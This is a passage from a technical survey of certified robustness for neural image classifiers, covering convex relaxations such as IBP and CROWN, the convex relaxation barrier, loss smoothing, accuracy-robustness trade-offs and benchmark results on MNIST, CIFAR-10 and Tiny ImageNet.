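Tighter relaxations might give exact bounds where IBP always leaves slack. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compares the common relaxations by which functions they can express. A relaxation can express a function if some finite ReLU network computes the function exactly and the relaxation gives that network's exact minimum and maximum on every input box. The comparison covers continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces.

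| Relaxation | One input, any shape | One input, only rising or only falling | One input, convex | Several inputs, convex and rising in each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | no | yes | no | no |
| CROWN with a fixed lower line | open | yes | yes | no |
| Triangle | open | yes | yes | no |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes | not covered |

The triangle relaxation encloses each ReLU in the smallest possible convex set. For an input $v$ between −1 and 1, this set is the triangle bounded by the lines 0, $v$ and $(v+1)/2$. No relaxation that treats each neuron separately can be tighter. A multi-neuron relaxation encloses several neurons of a layer together, so it can represent the fact that two of them are never large at the same time.

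IBP can give exact bounds for rising functions because they can be built from rising ramps. All the ramps are highest at the same end of the interval, so adding their separate maxima gives the true maximum. IBP does not give exact bounds for $|x|$, where one part falls as the other rises.

A tighter relaxation can also be exact on more of the networks that encode a given function. A convex function with ten bends and a flat stretch has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ natural encodings with one hidden layer, since each ReLU can be active to the left or right of its bend. The triangle relaxation is exact on all of them, but CROWN with its lower line fixed at zero is exact on only one. Baader, Müller and colleagues suggest that training with a tighter relaxation could therefore find better networks of the same size, if the optimisation worked.

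With two inputs, all the single-neuron methods fail on a very simple function. The larger of two numbers is

$$\max(x, y) = y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y).$$

For $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1. IBP gives $1 + 1 = 2$. The triangle relaxation gives $y + (x - y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2$, which is 3/2 when both inputs are 1. No other finite ReLU network for this function is exact under the triangle relaxation either. In a small enough region around a suitable point on the line $x = y$, every ReLU in such a network either keeps its state or switches exactly on that line. The network then reduces, without loss of precision, to the formula above, which is not exact under the relaxation.

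The failure is surprising because the exact maximum is easy to compute. The function increases in both inputs, so its maximum over a box is at the upper corner, and running the network once at that corner gives the value.

### The barrier on trained networks

These theorems concern the best network for a function, but a developer who already has a network needs to know how much a better relaxation would help on it. Salman, Yang and colleagues measured this in 2019 in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They proved that a large family of verifiers, including CROWN, DeepZ and Wong and Kolter's method, can never give tighter bounds than the best relaxation that treats each activation separately. They then computed that best relaxation exactly by solving optimisation problems for every neuron, which took more than 22 CPU-years.

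The table shows error rates for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact solver had an hour for each problem, and where it ran out of time its result is a range.

| Training and test radius | Error found by PGD | Exact solver | Best single-neuron relaxation | Fast relaxation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On PGD's perturbations, 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
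| On Wong and Kolter's bounds, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the PGD-trained network, the best relaxation improved on the fast one's error bound by about 10 points. Its bound was still at least 27 points too high, since the exact solver had proved that the error was no higher than 34.37%. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

The last row is the most encouraging for certified training, because even the fast bound was within 4 points of the exact error on a network trained with a relaxation. Salman and colleagues accept that the barrier does not necessarily matter for training, and cite Gowal and colleagues' success with IBP as an example.

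### Relaxing many neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations overcome the barrier for some functions. In the network for $\max(x, y)$, enclosing the ReLU's output jointly with $x - y$ and $y$ is enough. The relaxation then includes the constraint $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y) \le 1 - y$, and adding $y$ to both sides gives an upper bound of exactly 1 on $\max(x, y)$.

However, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that no such method is complete, even if it encloses all the neurons of a layer as tightly as possible. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and computes

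$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5),$$

followed by $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$. The lowest possible output is 1. The inputs $(-1,-1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ produce the hidden values $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. A convex set that contains both must also contain their midpoint $(1, 1)$, which no input can produce and where the output would be 0. The relaxation passes only a convex set to the next layer, so it cannot prove any lower bound above 0.

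Enclosing several layers together doesn't fix this problem. If a method encloses at most a fixed fraction of a network's layers at a time, one can insert layers that pass their input through unchanged between the two halves of the example, until the method never encloses both halves together. Scaling up the output weights then makes the error as large as desired. Mao and colleagues checked all their proofs in Lean, a computer proof checker.

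One way to make the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation exact is to add neurons that clip the network's output to its true range. This leaves the network's real outputs unchanged and removes values that the relaxation allows but the network can't produce. However, adding these neurons requires knowing the exact bounds that the verifier was supposed to find. The construction therefore proves that a network with exact bounds exists, but it doesn't provide a way to verify networks.

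Mao and colleagues contrast this with the failure of single-neuron methods on $\max(x,y)$, but they judge the two by different standards. The clip only has to give exact bounds on one input region, chosen in advance, and IBP can do that too. On the unit square, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \max(x,y))$ equals $\max(x,y)$, and IBP's bounds on it are exactly $[0, 1]$. Its bounds are not exact on smaller boxes, which is a failure by the impossibility theorem's standard. The multi-neuron method's advantage here is that it is exact for the unclipped network on every box.

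The other way is to split the input region into pieces that each remain a single convex shape after every layer. The relaxation is exact on such pieces. Branch and bound with this relaxation never needs more pieces in the worst case than with a single-neuron relaxation, and in one constructed example it needs exponentially fewer than with CROWN. However, each piece takes more computation to bound, and Mao and colleagues leave practical algorithms to future work.

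### Finding a certifiable network by training

Any continuous function can be approximated by a network whose interval bounds are tight to within a little slack, so a lack of expressive power cannot explain low certified accuracy on a benchmark. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training fails to find a certifiable network, either the architecture was too small or the optimiser failed. A network can also be certifiable on its training images but not on new ones.

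Jovanović and colleagues found that training on tighter bounds gave worse results on MNIST, even though tighter bounds waste less of a network's capacity. They attributed this to jumps in the loss and its sensitivity to the weights, which would mean that the size of the bounds is not the only problem. When they repeated the comparison on six combinations of dataset and network, IBP gave the highest certified accuracy in five and was 0.7 points behind the best method in the sixth. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP reached 29.0%, compared with 20.0% to 24.3% for the three tighter methods that fitted in memory.

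To measure sensitivity, they move the first layer's weights a distance $t$ along the gradient and write the output bounds as a function of $t$. With IBP, the bounds are piecewise linear at any network depth. With DeepZ and CROWN, the bounds are ratios of polynomials with degree at most $2 \cdot 3^B M^{B+1}$ for layers of $M$ neurons, where $B$ is one less than the number of hidden layers. For three hidden layers of 100 neurons, this limit is 18 million. Such functions can have many local minima where training gets stuck.

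The best evidence that jumps do harm comes from an experiment in which Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened IBP's bounds. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU. The others widened the intervals by less, so their bounds were strictly tighter, but the amount jumped as the weights changed. With the widening set to 2, the fixed-widening version reached 73.4% certified accuracy on MNIST. The version with the fewest jumps reached 78.3%, so its tighter bounds outweighed the harm from its jumps. Certified accuracy fell to 68.0% when jumps were 100 times as frequent, 24.9% at 300 times, and 11.3% at 1,000 times, which is what a network gets by giving every image the same label.

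None of their repaired versions of the tighter relaxations trained better networks than IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, leave the relaxation alone and smooth the loss instead. If $L(\theta)$ is the loss for weights $\theta$, they minimise its average over small random changes to the weights:

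$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[ L(\theta + z) \big].$$

Unlike randomised smoothing, this method adds noise to the weights, and only during training. The finished network has fixed weights, and its certificates are ordinary proofs.

Averaging over noise in the weights smooths out jumps in the bound. In one example from Balauca and colleagues, CROWN's lower bound on a neuron is 1 when a weight $w$ is zero or negative and $w$ when it is positive, so the bound drops from 1 to 0 as $w$ passes zero. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the averaged bound is about 0.70 at $w = 0$ and changes gradually on both sides. They prove that the smoothed loss has no jumps, provided the original loss doesn't grow too fast. The effect of smoothing depends heavily on the amount of noise. On one small network, $\sigma = 10^{-6}$ left a bad local minimum in place, $5 \times 10^{-5}$ removed it,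 and $5 \times 10^{-4}$ made the loss almost flat.

Balauca and colleagues' first training method, PGPE, does not calculate a gradient. It tries pairs of opposite random changes to the weights, compares the losses, and moves the weights in the direction that gave the lower loss. The table gives certified accuracy for a small convolutional network. The researchers used the same complete verifier throughout, so they tested every network equally strictly, whichever bound it was trained with.

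| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary training | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, ordinary training | CROWN, PGPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 74.00% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 34.09% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 21.75% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, the tighter bound does better in every row, which supports the view that the shape of the loss causes the paradox. But part of the reversal comes from IBP getting worse. PGPE is a weak optimiser that explores only 128 directions at a time, and it lowered IBP's results by 3.2 to 4.2 points in every row. At the two larger radii, ordinary IBP training is still the best of the four. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large perturbations need the stronger restriction that IBP puts on the weights.

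Their second method, randomised gradient smoothing, averages ordinary gradients at two randomly changed copies of the weights. It is up to 40 times faster than PGPE. But averaging gradients misses any jump between the sampled points, so the method isn't guaranteed to follow the smoothed loss when the original loss has jumps. Its results are therefore weaker evidence than PGPE's about the cause of the paradox, though more useful in practice.

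On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a network with 281,000 parameters reached 54.91% certified accuracy with smoothed CROWN training, compared with 53.81% for MTL-IBP and 45.36% for IBP. CROWN training without smoothing reached 53.16%, still well above IBP, so the paradox doesn't appear in every setting. With 1.25 million parameters, smoothed CROWN training reached 59.34%, compared with 56.36% for MTL-IBP.

Training with CROWN's bounds takes too much computation on the 17.2-million-parameter network that the leading methods use. MTL-IBP, whose bound takes less computation, reaches 63.24% on that network, which is still better than the result from CROWN's bounds on a smaller network. Balauca and colleagues add that nobody knows whether jumps, roughness and sensitivity are the only causes of the paradox.

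## What robustness costs in accuracy on natural data

Most inputs to a deployed classifier are natural, so a loss of clean accuracy does harm every day, even if the classifier is never attacked. In the CTBENCH benchmark, IBP training at 8/255 nearly halved one architecture's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, point out that a designer who has to choose between accuracy and robustness might give up robustness.

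### A task where the conflict is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe a classification task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, however much data it learns from. The label $y$ is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the input has $d + 1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim N(\eta y,\, 1).$$

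With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the feature $x_1$ alone gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of each other feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of these features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

An adversary who may change every feature by $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift all the weak features towards the wrong label. Their average then has a mean of $-0.03y$, and a classifier that relies on this average is right only 0.13% of the time. The same adversary can hardly affect $x_1$, which is always −1 or +1.

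Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta ,$$

which is $19\delta$ for $p = 0.95$. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose features disagree. After the attack, 95% of inputs have an $x_1$ that points to the true label and weak features that point to the other one. Natural data contain such inputs too, but only 5% of the time, and there the weak features are right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on at most 1% of natural inputs, which is a fifth of these mixed cases. Under attack it is right only where it was wrong before, so it gets at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. (Making its mistakes on other inputs would gain it less.)

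A classifier that uses only $x_1$ scores 95% on both measures. Robustness in this task lowers clean accuracy by about five points, and a better training method can't prevent the loss, because it comes from the data.

### Classes that lie far apart

Yang and colleagues reply that real image classes don't overlap in this way. They measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances they found, beside the usual attack radius.

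| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | Attack radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

These figures leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet's classes). In all four datasets, the smallest distance is more than twice the attack radius.

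If any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than $r$. It assigns every input to the class with the nearest member. After such a change, an image is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so its predicted class stays the same. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the standard radius.

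The theorem depends on the distance between the whole classes, including every image that could occur, but the measurements cover only the images in the dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but I think it matters more than they allow, because data from Tsipras and colleagues' task would pass the same test even though accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflict in that task. Two random inputs with 10,000 weak features nearly always differ by a large amount in at least one of those features. In a sample of 50,000 inputs, the closest pair with different labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, over 60 times the adversary's radius of 0.06.

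The measurements show that a robust and accurate classifier exists for the images in these benchmarks. Human vision is better evidence that one exists for new images, since Bartoldson and colleagues' volunteers could still recognise most of the attacked pictures.

Yang and colleagues' experiments point to poor generalisation in robust networks as a different cause of the lost accuracy. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an attack accuracy of about 93% on training images and 43.51% on test images, against ten steps of PGD. Its clean accuracy was 99.84% on training images and 83.51% on test images. Dropout, a common remedy that randomly switches off neurons during training, helped some methods. With TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and perturbed images, it raised attack accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% and left clean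 accuracy almost unchanged. With plain adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but didn't improve attack accuracy.

### How much data robust learning needs

A gap of 50 points between training and test images suggests that the dataset is too small. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that too little data can cause such a gap even in a very simple task. The two classes are Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, centred on $\theta$ and $-\theta$. Each coordinate of $\theta$ is about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of order $d^{1/4}$.

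One labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result, $w = yx$, as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is mostly noise, but the small signal in every coordinate adds up to a score of about $d$ in favour of the right class, and the noise in a new input rarely outweighs that.

An adversary who changes every coordinate by $\epsilon$ lowers the score by $\epsilon \sum_j |w_j|$. Since the weights are mostly noise of size $\sigma$, this is roughly $\epsilon d \sigma$, which exceeds $d$ unless $\epsilon$ is tiny. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise in the weights to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Ignoring constants, the classifier then withstands the attack once

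$$n \ge \epsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \epsilon^2 \sqrt{d}.$$

Schmidt and colleagues show that with fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to one half, no better than always giving the same answer. This conflict between robustness and accuracy disappears with enough data, unlike the one in Tsipras and colleagues' task.

The result depends heavily on the distribution. In a second task, every feature is −1 or +1, much as most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust, but one that first rounds each feature to −1 or +1 needs only one example. This may help explain why robustness has been so much easier to achieve on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

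The additional examples may not need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into two parts, which measure accuracy on clean inputs and whether predictions stay the same under perturbation. Measuring the second part requires no labels, so a developer can reduce it with unlabelled images.

However, more data doesn't necessarily reduce the clean accuracy lost by training for robustness. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when they had few training images, especially on MNIST, and lowered it when they used the full datasets. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that adding data can widen the clean-accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models in both Gaussian and binary tasks. They also work out when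 further data will begin to shrink the gap.

Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that the gap in clean accuracy shrinks with enough data and computing power. RobustBench's record model, which was trained on 300 million synthetic images, has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, about ten points above Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network. It is also far larger, so the synthetic images don't account for all of the improvement. The remaining gap is probably a few points, since the noise-trained vision transformer in *PRBench* reached 98.04%.

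### Learners that must look outside their class

Adversarial training also limits the learner to one kind of model, because the developer fixes an architecture and then looks for the weights with the lowest loss on attacked training images. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this approach can fail even with unlimited data.

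The VC dimension of a class of classifiers measures its complexity as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees that a learner can pick a good classifier from the class if it has enough examples. A learner that always picks from the class is called proper. In robust learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees only that some improper learner succeeds, meaning one that may return a classifier from outside the class. This learner sometimes needs a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension.

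The proof uses 300 well-separated inputs, all labeled "positive". Each classifier in the class predicts "positive" almost everywhere, but is wrong at one point in the perturbation set of each of 100 of these inputs. For every choice of 100 inputs, the class contains a classifier with errors in those inputs' perturbation sets, and no two classifiers are wrong at the same point. The VC dimension of this class is at most 1.

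If the data come only from the 200 inputs where one classifier in the class has no flaw, that classifier is perfectly robust. A learner that has seen 100 examples can avoid classifiers with flaws near those inputs, but it can't tell which of the remaining 200 inputs occur in the data. Half of them do, so on average half of its classifier's flaws will matter, and its robust error will be at least 25%. With a large enough version of the class, the learner fails in the same way for any fixed number of examples. A classifier that always answers "positive" would be perfectly robust, but the learner can't use it because it isn't in the class.

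Nobody has shown that neural networks on images behave like this artificial class. But the theorem means that poor results from adversarial training, even on a huge training set, don't prove that the data make robustness impossible.

### The inputs that a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues look for the cause of adversarial examples in the vast number of meaningless inputs that networks confidently classify. For each class, they study the network's perceptual manifold, which they define as the set of all inputs for which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. Clean accuracy depends only on natural images, so ordinary training puts little pressure on the network to exclude other inputs from this set.

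To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network's probability for the class passes 0.9. They then estimate the set's dimension from the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions, using the participation ratio:

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If all the variances are equal, this is the number of directions. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is $36/18 = 2$, because one direction has most of the variance. A second estimate, based on each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gives only a lower bound in high dimensions.

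The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 0% robust accuracy, compared with about 10 for natural images of a single class. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the ratio was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, had a ratio of more than 135,000 for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and much the same for a string of random letters.

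They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench, whose accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to over 70%. The dimension fell clearly as this accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce it. For the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250, still 25 times the figure for natural images. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

For most networks, the samples looked like noise. In a network with 71.07% attack accuracy, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and these classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In a network with 43.21% attack accuracy, no sample was recognisable and every class had a ratio above 1,300.

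Salvatore and colleagues explain the link with a simple model in which the accepted set is a filled ellipsoid of dimension $d$ in a space of dimension $D$. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With $D = 3072$, this is about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid, and in their simulation it fell to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. A higher-dimensional set is therefore closer to everything else, including natural images of other classes. In the trained networks, the squared distance fell from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets towards zero for the highest.

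The correlation is convincing, but the proposed cause is less certain. An adversary at 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by a squared distance of at most about 3, which is far too small for the ellipsoid model to explain a successful attack. The fixed threshold of 0.9 may also exaggerate the difference between networks. Ordinary networks often give correctly classified test images a probability of at least 0.95, while robust networks often give them 0.6 to 0.7, so the measured set for a robust network probably leaves out most of the images that the network classifies correctly.

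The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figure of about 10 describes natural photographs, while a person also accepts a photograph with a little noise in every pixel. Any classifier that is confidently right throughout an $\ell_\infty$ ball accepts a full-dimensional set. The set's participation ratio can still be low, because those small changes add little variance. Robustness therefore requires a set that is thin in most directions, and is impossible if the set has low dimension in the strict sense.

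### What certified training achieves

Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH because papers on certified training had compared methods with different verifiers, schedules and amounts of tuning. They trained every method on the same seven-layer convolutional architecture, tuned all of them systematically and fixed errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. Kaulen and colleagues later retuned several of the methods on that architecture, and the last column of the table gives a retuned network they chose for comparison with CTBENCH's. EDAC is a stronger form of adversarial training, and SABR and MTL-IBP are the methods that combine interval bounds with an attack.

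| Data and radius | Training | Clean | Attack | Certified | Retuned: clean / certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Ordinary | 91.27% | – | – | – |
| | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | – |
| | EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | about 0% | – |
| | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| | SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
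| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 91.27% | – | – | – |
| | PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% | – |
| | EDAC | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0% | – |
| | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| | SABR | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Ordinary | 47.96% | – | – | – |
| | PGD | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% | – |
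| | EDAC | 46.79% | 33.16% | about 0% | – |
| | IBP | 26.77% | 19.84% | 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| | SABR | 30.58% | 21.16% | 20.96% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so even ordinarily trained networks classify fewer than half of its images correctly. CTBENCH doesn't report these networks' accuracy under attack, but such accuracy is usually close to zero at 8/255.

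On easier data, robust training lowers clean accuracy very little. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, a network trained with TAPS (which uses IBP for the first layers and PGD for the rest) had a clean accuracy of 99.16%, compared with 99.50% for ordinary training. Its certified accuracy was 98.52%.

At a radius of 0.3, a verifier could not certify any of the networks from six certified-training methods on 452 of the 10,000 MNIST test images. If the networks failed independently, the expected number of such images would be about zero. Mao and colleagues suggest that each image has an intrinsic difficulty, which would help explain why very different methods get similar scores.

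### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Every certified-training method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing single networks can favour whichever method was tuned for the preferred measure. Kaulen and colleagues instead compare the whole trade-off curve of each method. For each one, they look for the Pareto front, the set of networks for which no other network found in the search has higher accuracy on one measure without having lower accuracy on the other.

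The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the settings affect both accuracies and uses it to choose the next settings to try. The settings include the learning rate, the training schedule, the training radius and the weights in the loss. The search runs for 100 trials from each of three random seeds, which gives 300 trained networks per method and benchmark. Fast incomplete verifiers score the networks during the search. A complete verifier then checks a selection from the front, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

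The table gives clean and certified accuracy at the two ends of each CIFAR-10 curve and at a point near the middle.

| Radius | Method | Highest clean accuracy | Middle | Highest certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | IBP | 75.26% / 54.29% | 71.40% / 55.54% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 83.10% / 60.03% | 81.96% / 64.11% | 79.90% / 64.49% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 81.54% / 62.82% | 79.87% / 64.54% | 79.10% / 64.61% |
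| 8/255 | IBP | 62.20% / 28.33% | 56.87% / 32.83% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 59.12% / 28.68% | 58.12% / 31.55% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 58.82% / 32.55% | 55.03% / 34.72% | 51.87% / 35.74% |

At 2/255, SABR is the better choice when clean accuracy matters more, while MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy. But MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is only 0.12 points above SABR's, and results varied between training runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points. The trade-off between the two methods is clearer on Tiny ImageNet, where a SABR network reached 42.10% clean and 27.42% certified accuracy, compared with 39.75% and 30.67% for MTL-IBP.

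At 8/255, plain IBP is competitive with the newer methods and has the highest clean accuracy of the three. Much of its improvement came from giving more weight to the ordinary loss on clean images, which Gowal and colleagues had included but later work dropped. The final weight on this loss was between 0.64 and 0.76 for the three IBP networks in the table.

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that IBP-based training has made only marginal progress at large radii since it began. This is true of certified accuracy, which at 8/255 has risen from 32.04% for Gowal and colleagues' 2018 network to 35.74% for the best network in the table. At 2/255, the best certified accuracy rose much more over the same period, from 53.89% to 64.61%. But clean accuracy at 8/255 has improved more than certified accuracy, from 49.49% for the 2018 network to 58.82% for the MTL-IBP network with 32.55% certified accuracy.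 Plain IBP now reaches 56.87% at a similar certified accuracy, so most of this gain came from training the old method better.

All these figures are somewhat too high, because the field usually tunes on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a fifth of the training images to choose the settings, the curves were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues had made a similar check on one method and found a difference of only 0.08 points. A search over 300 networks has many more chances to pick one that happens to suit the test images, so the inflation is probably larger for the retuned results than for most of the older ones.

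### Separating the cost of robustness from the cost of proof

Certified training aims for a network that resists attacks and whose robustness a verifier can prove, while adversarial training aims only for resistance to attacks. Because the CTBENCH networks share an architecture, the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained network can be used to split the total loss in clean accuracy between these two aims. This table uses EDAC for adversarial training and MTL-IBP for certified training.

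| Data and radius | Clean accuracy lost from ordinary to adversarial training | Further loss from adversarial to certified training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2.1 points | 10.4 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.3 points | 24.7 points |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 1.2 points | 10.8 points |

In all three settings, making the network provably robust lowers natural accuracy more than making it resist attacks. With Kaulen and colleagues' retuned MTL-IBP networks, the further loss of accuracy falls to 9.3 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 7.0 points on Tiny ImageNet, but stays at about 25 points at 8/255.

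Nearly all of this loss of clean accuracy arises during training, which pushes the network towards weights that keep its intervals narrow. Once the MTL-IBP networks are trained, the verifier certifies almost every image that they still classify correctly under attack. The exceptions make up at most 3.3% of the test images at 2/255 and 0.6% at 8/255.

The split relies on attack accuracy being close to robust accuracy for the EDAC networks. If AutoAttack missed many of those networks' adversarial examples, some of the further loss would be due to real robustness. Years of stronger attacks have barely lowered attack accuracy for adversarially trained networks, so the error in the split is probably small.

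Certified training also lowers accuracy under attack. At 8/255, the EDAC network withstands attack on 42.48% of test images, while the MTL-IBP network has a certified accuracy of 35.41%, about 7 points lower. RobustBench's record accuracy under attack, 75.28%, is almost 40 points above the best certified accuracy among Kaulen and colleagues' networks at that radius. But the record network is far larger and was trained on far more images, so these figures don't show how much of that gap comes from requiring a proof.

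## What a robustness certificate leaves out

Certified training gives up a good deal of clean accuracy in return for a proof that the network's prediction is correct throughout one perturbation set. An adversary can still use a change outside that set, and some changes inside it can alter the correct label. A certificate computed for a new, unlabelled image also doesn't show that the predicted class is right. The proof may not hold for the deployed network either, because computers round their results and verifiers contain bugs.

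### Other norms, rotations and patches

A robustness proof for the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 doesn't cover the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5, or the reverse, because neither ball contains the other. The $\ell_\infty$ ball lets an adversary change all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 each, which is an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.74. The $\ell_2$ ball lets an adversary change a single value by 0.5, or about 127 of the 255 steps, where the $\ell_\infty$ ball allows only 8.

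Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, measured the effect on a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. They trained networks with SABR for one norm at a time, then with their own method, CURE, for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ together. The table also includes the $\ell_1$ norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes.

| Training | Clean | Certified, $\ell_\infty$ (8/255) | Certified, $\ell_2$ (0.5) | Certified, $\ell_1$ (1.0) | Certified, all three |
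| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For $\ell_\infty$ | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| For $\ell_2$ | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| CURE, from scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| CURE, fine-tuned from $\ell_\infty$ | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

The low figures may understate the networks' robustness, but the $\ell_\infty$ network has a guarantee for all three norms on only 3.5% of test images.

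CURE trains on whichever of the two norms gives the higher interval-based loss, and adds a term that brings their bounds closer together. Training from scratch this way lowers clean accuracy and $\ell_\infty$ certified accuracy by about two points each, which is small compared with the gain on the other norms.

The benefit extends to some changes the networks never saw in training. Jiang and colleagues used a verifier built for geometric transformations to certify the $\ell_\infty$ network on 27.8% of images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and the best CURE network on 35.1%. Certified accuracy against an adversary who may repaint any 2×2-pixel square rose from 0.0% to 16.0%.

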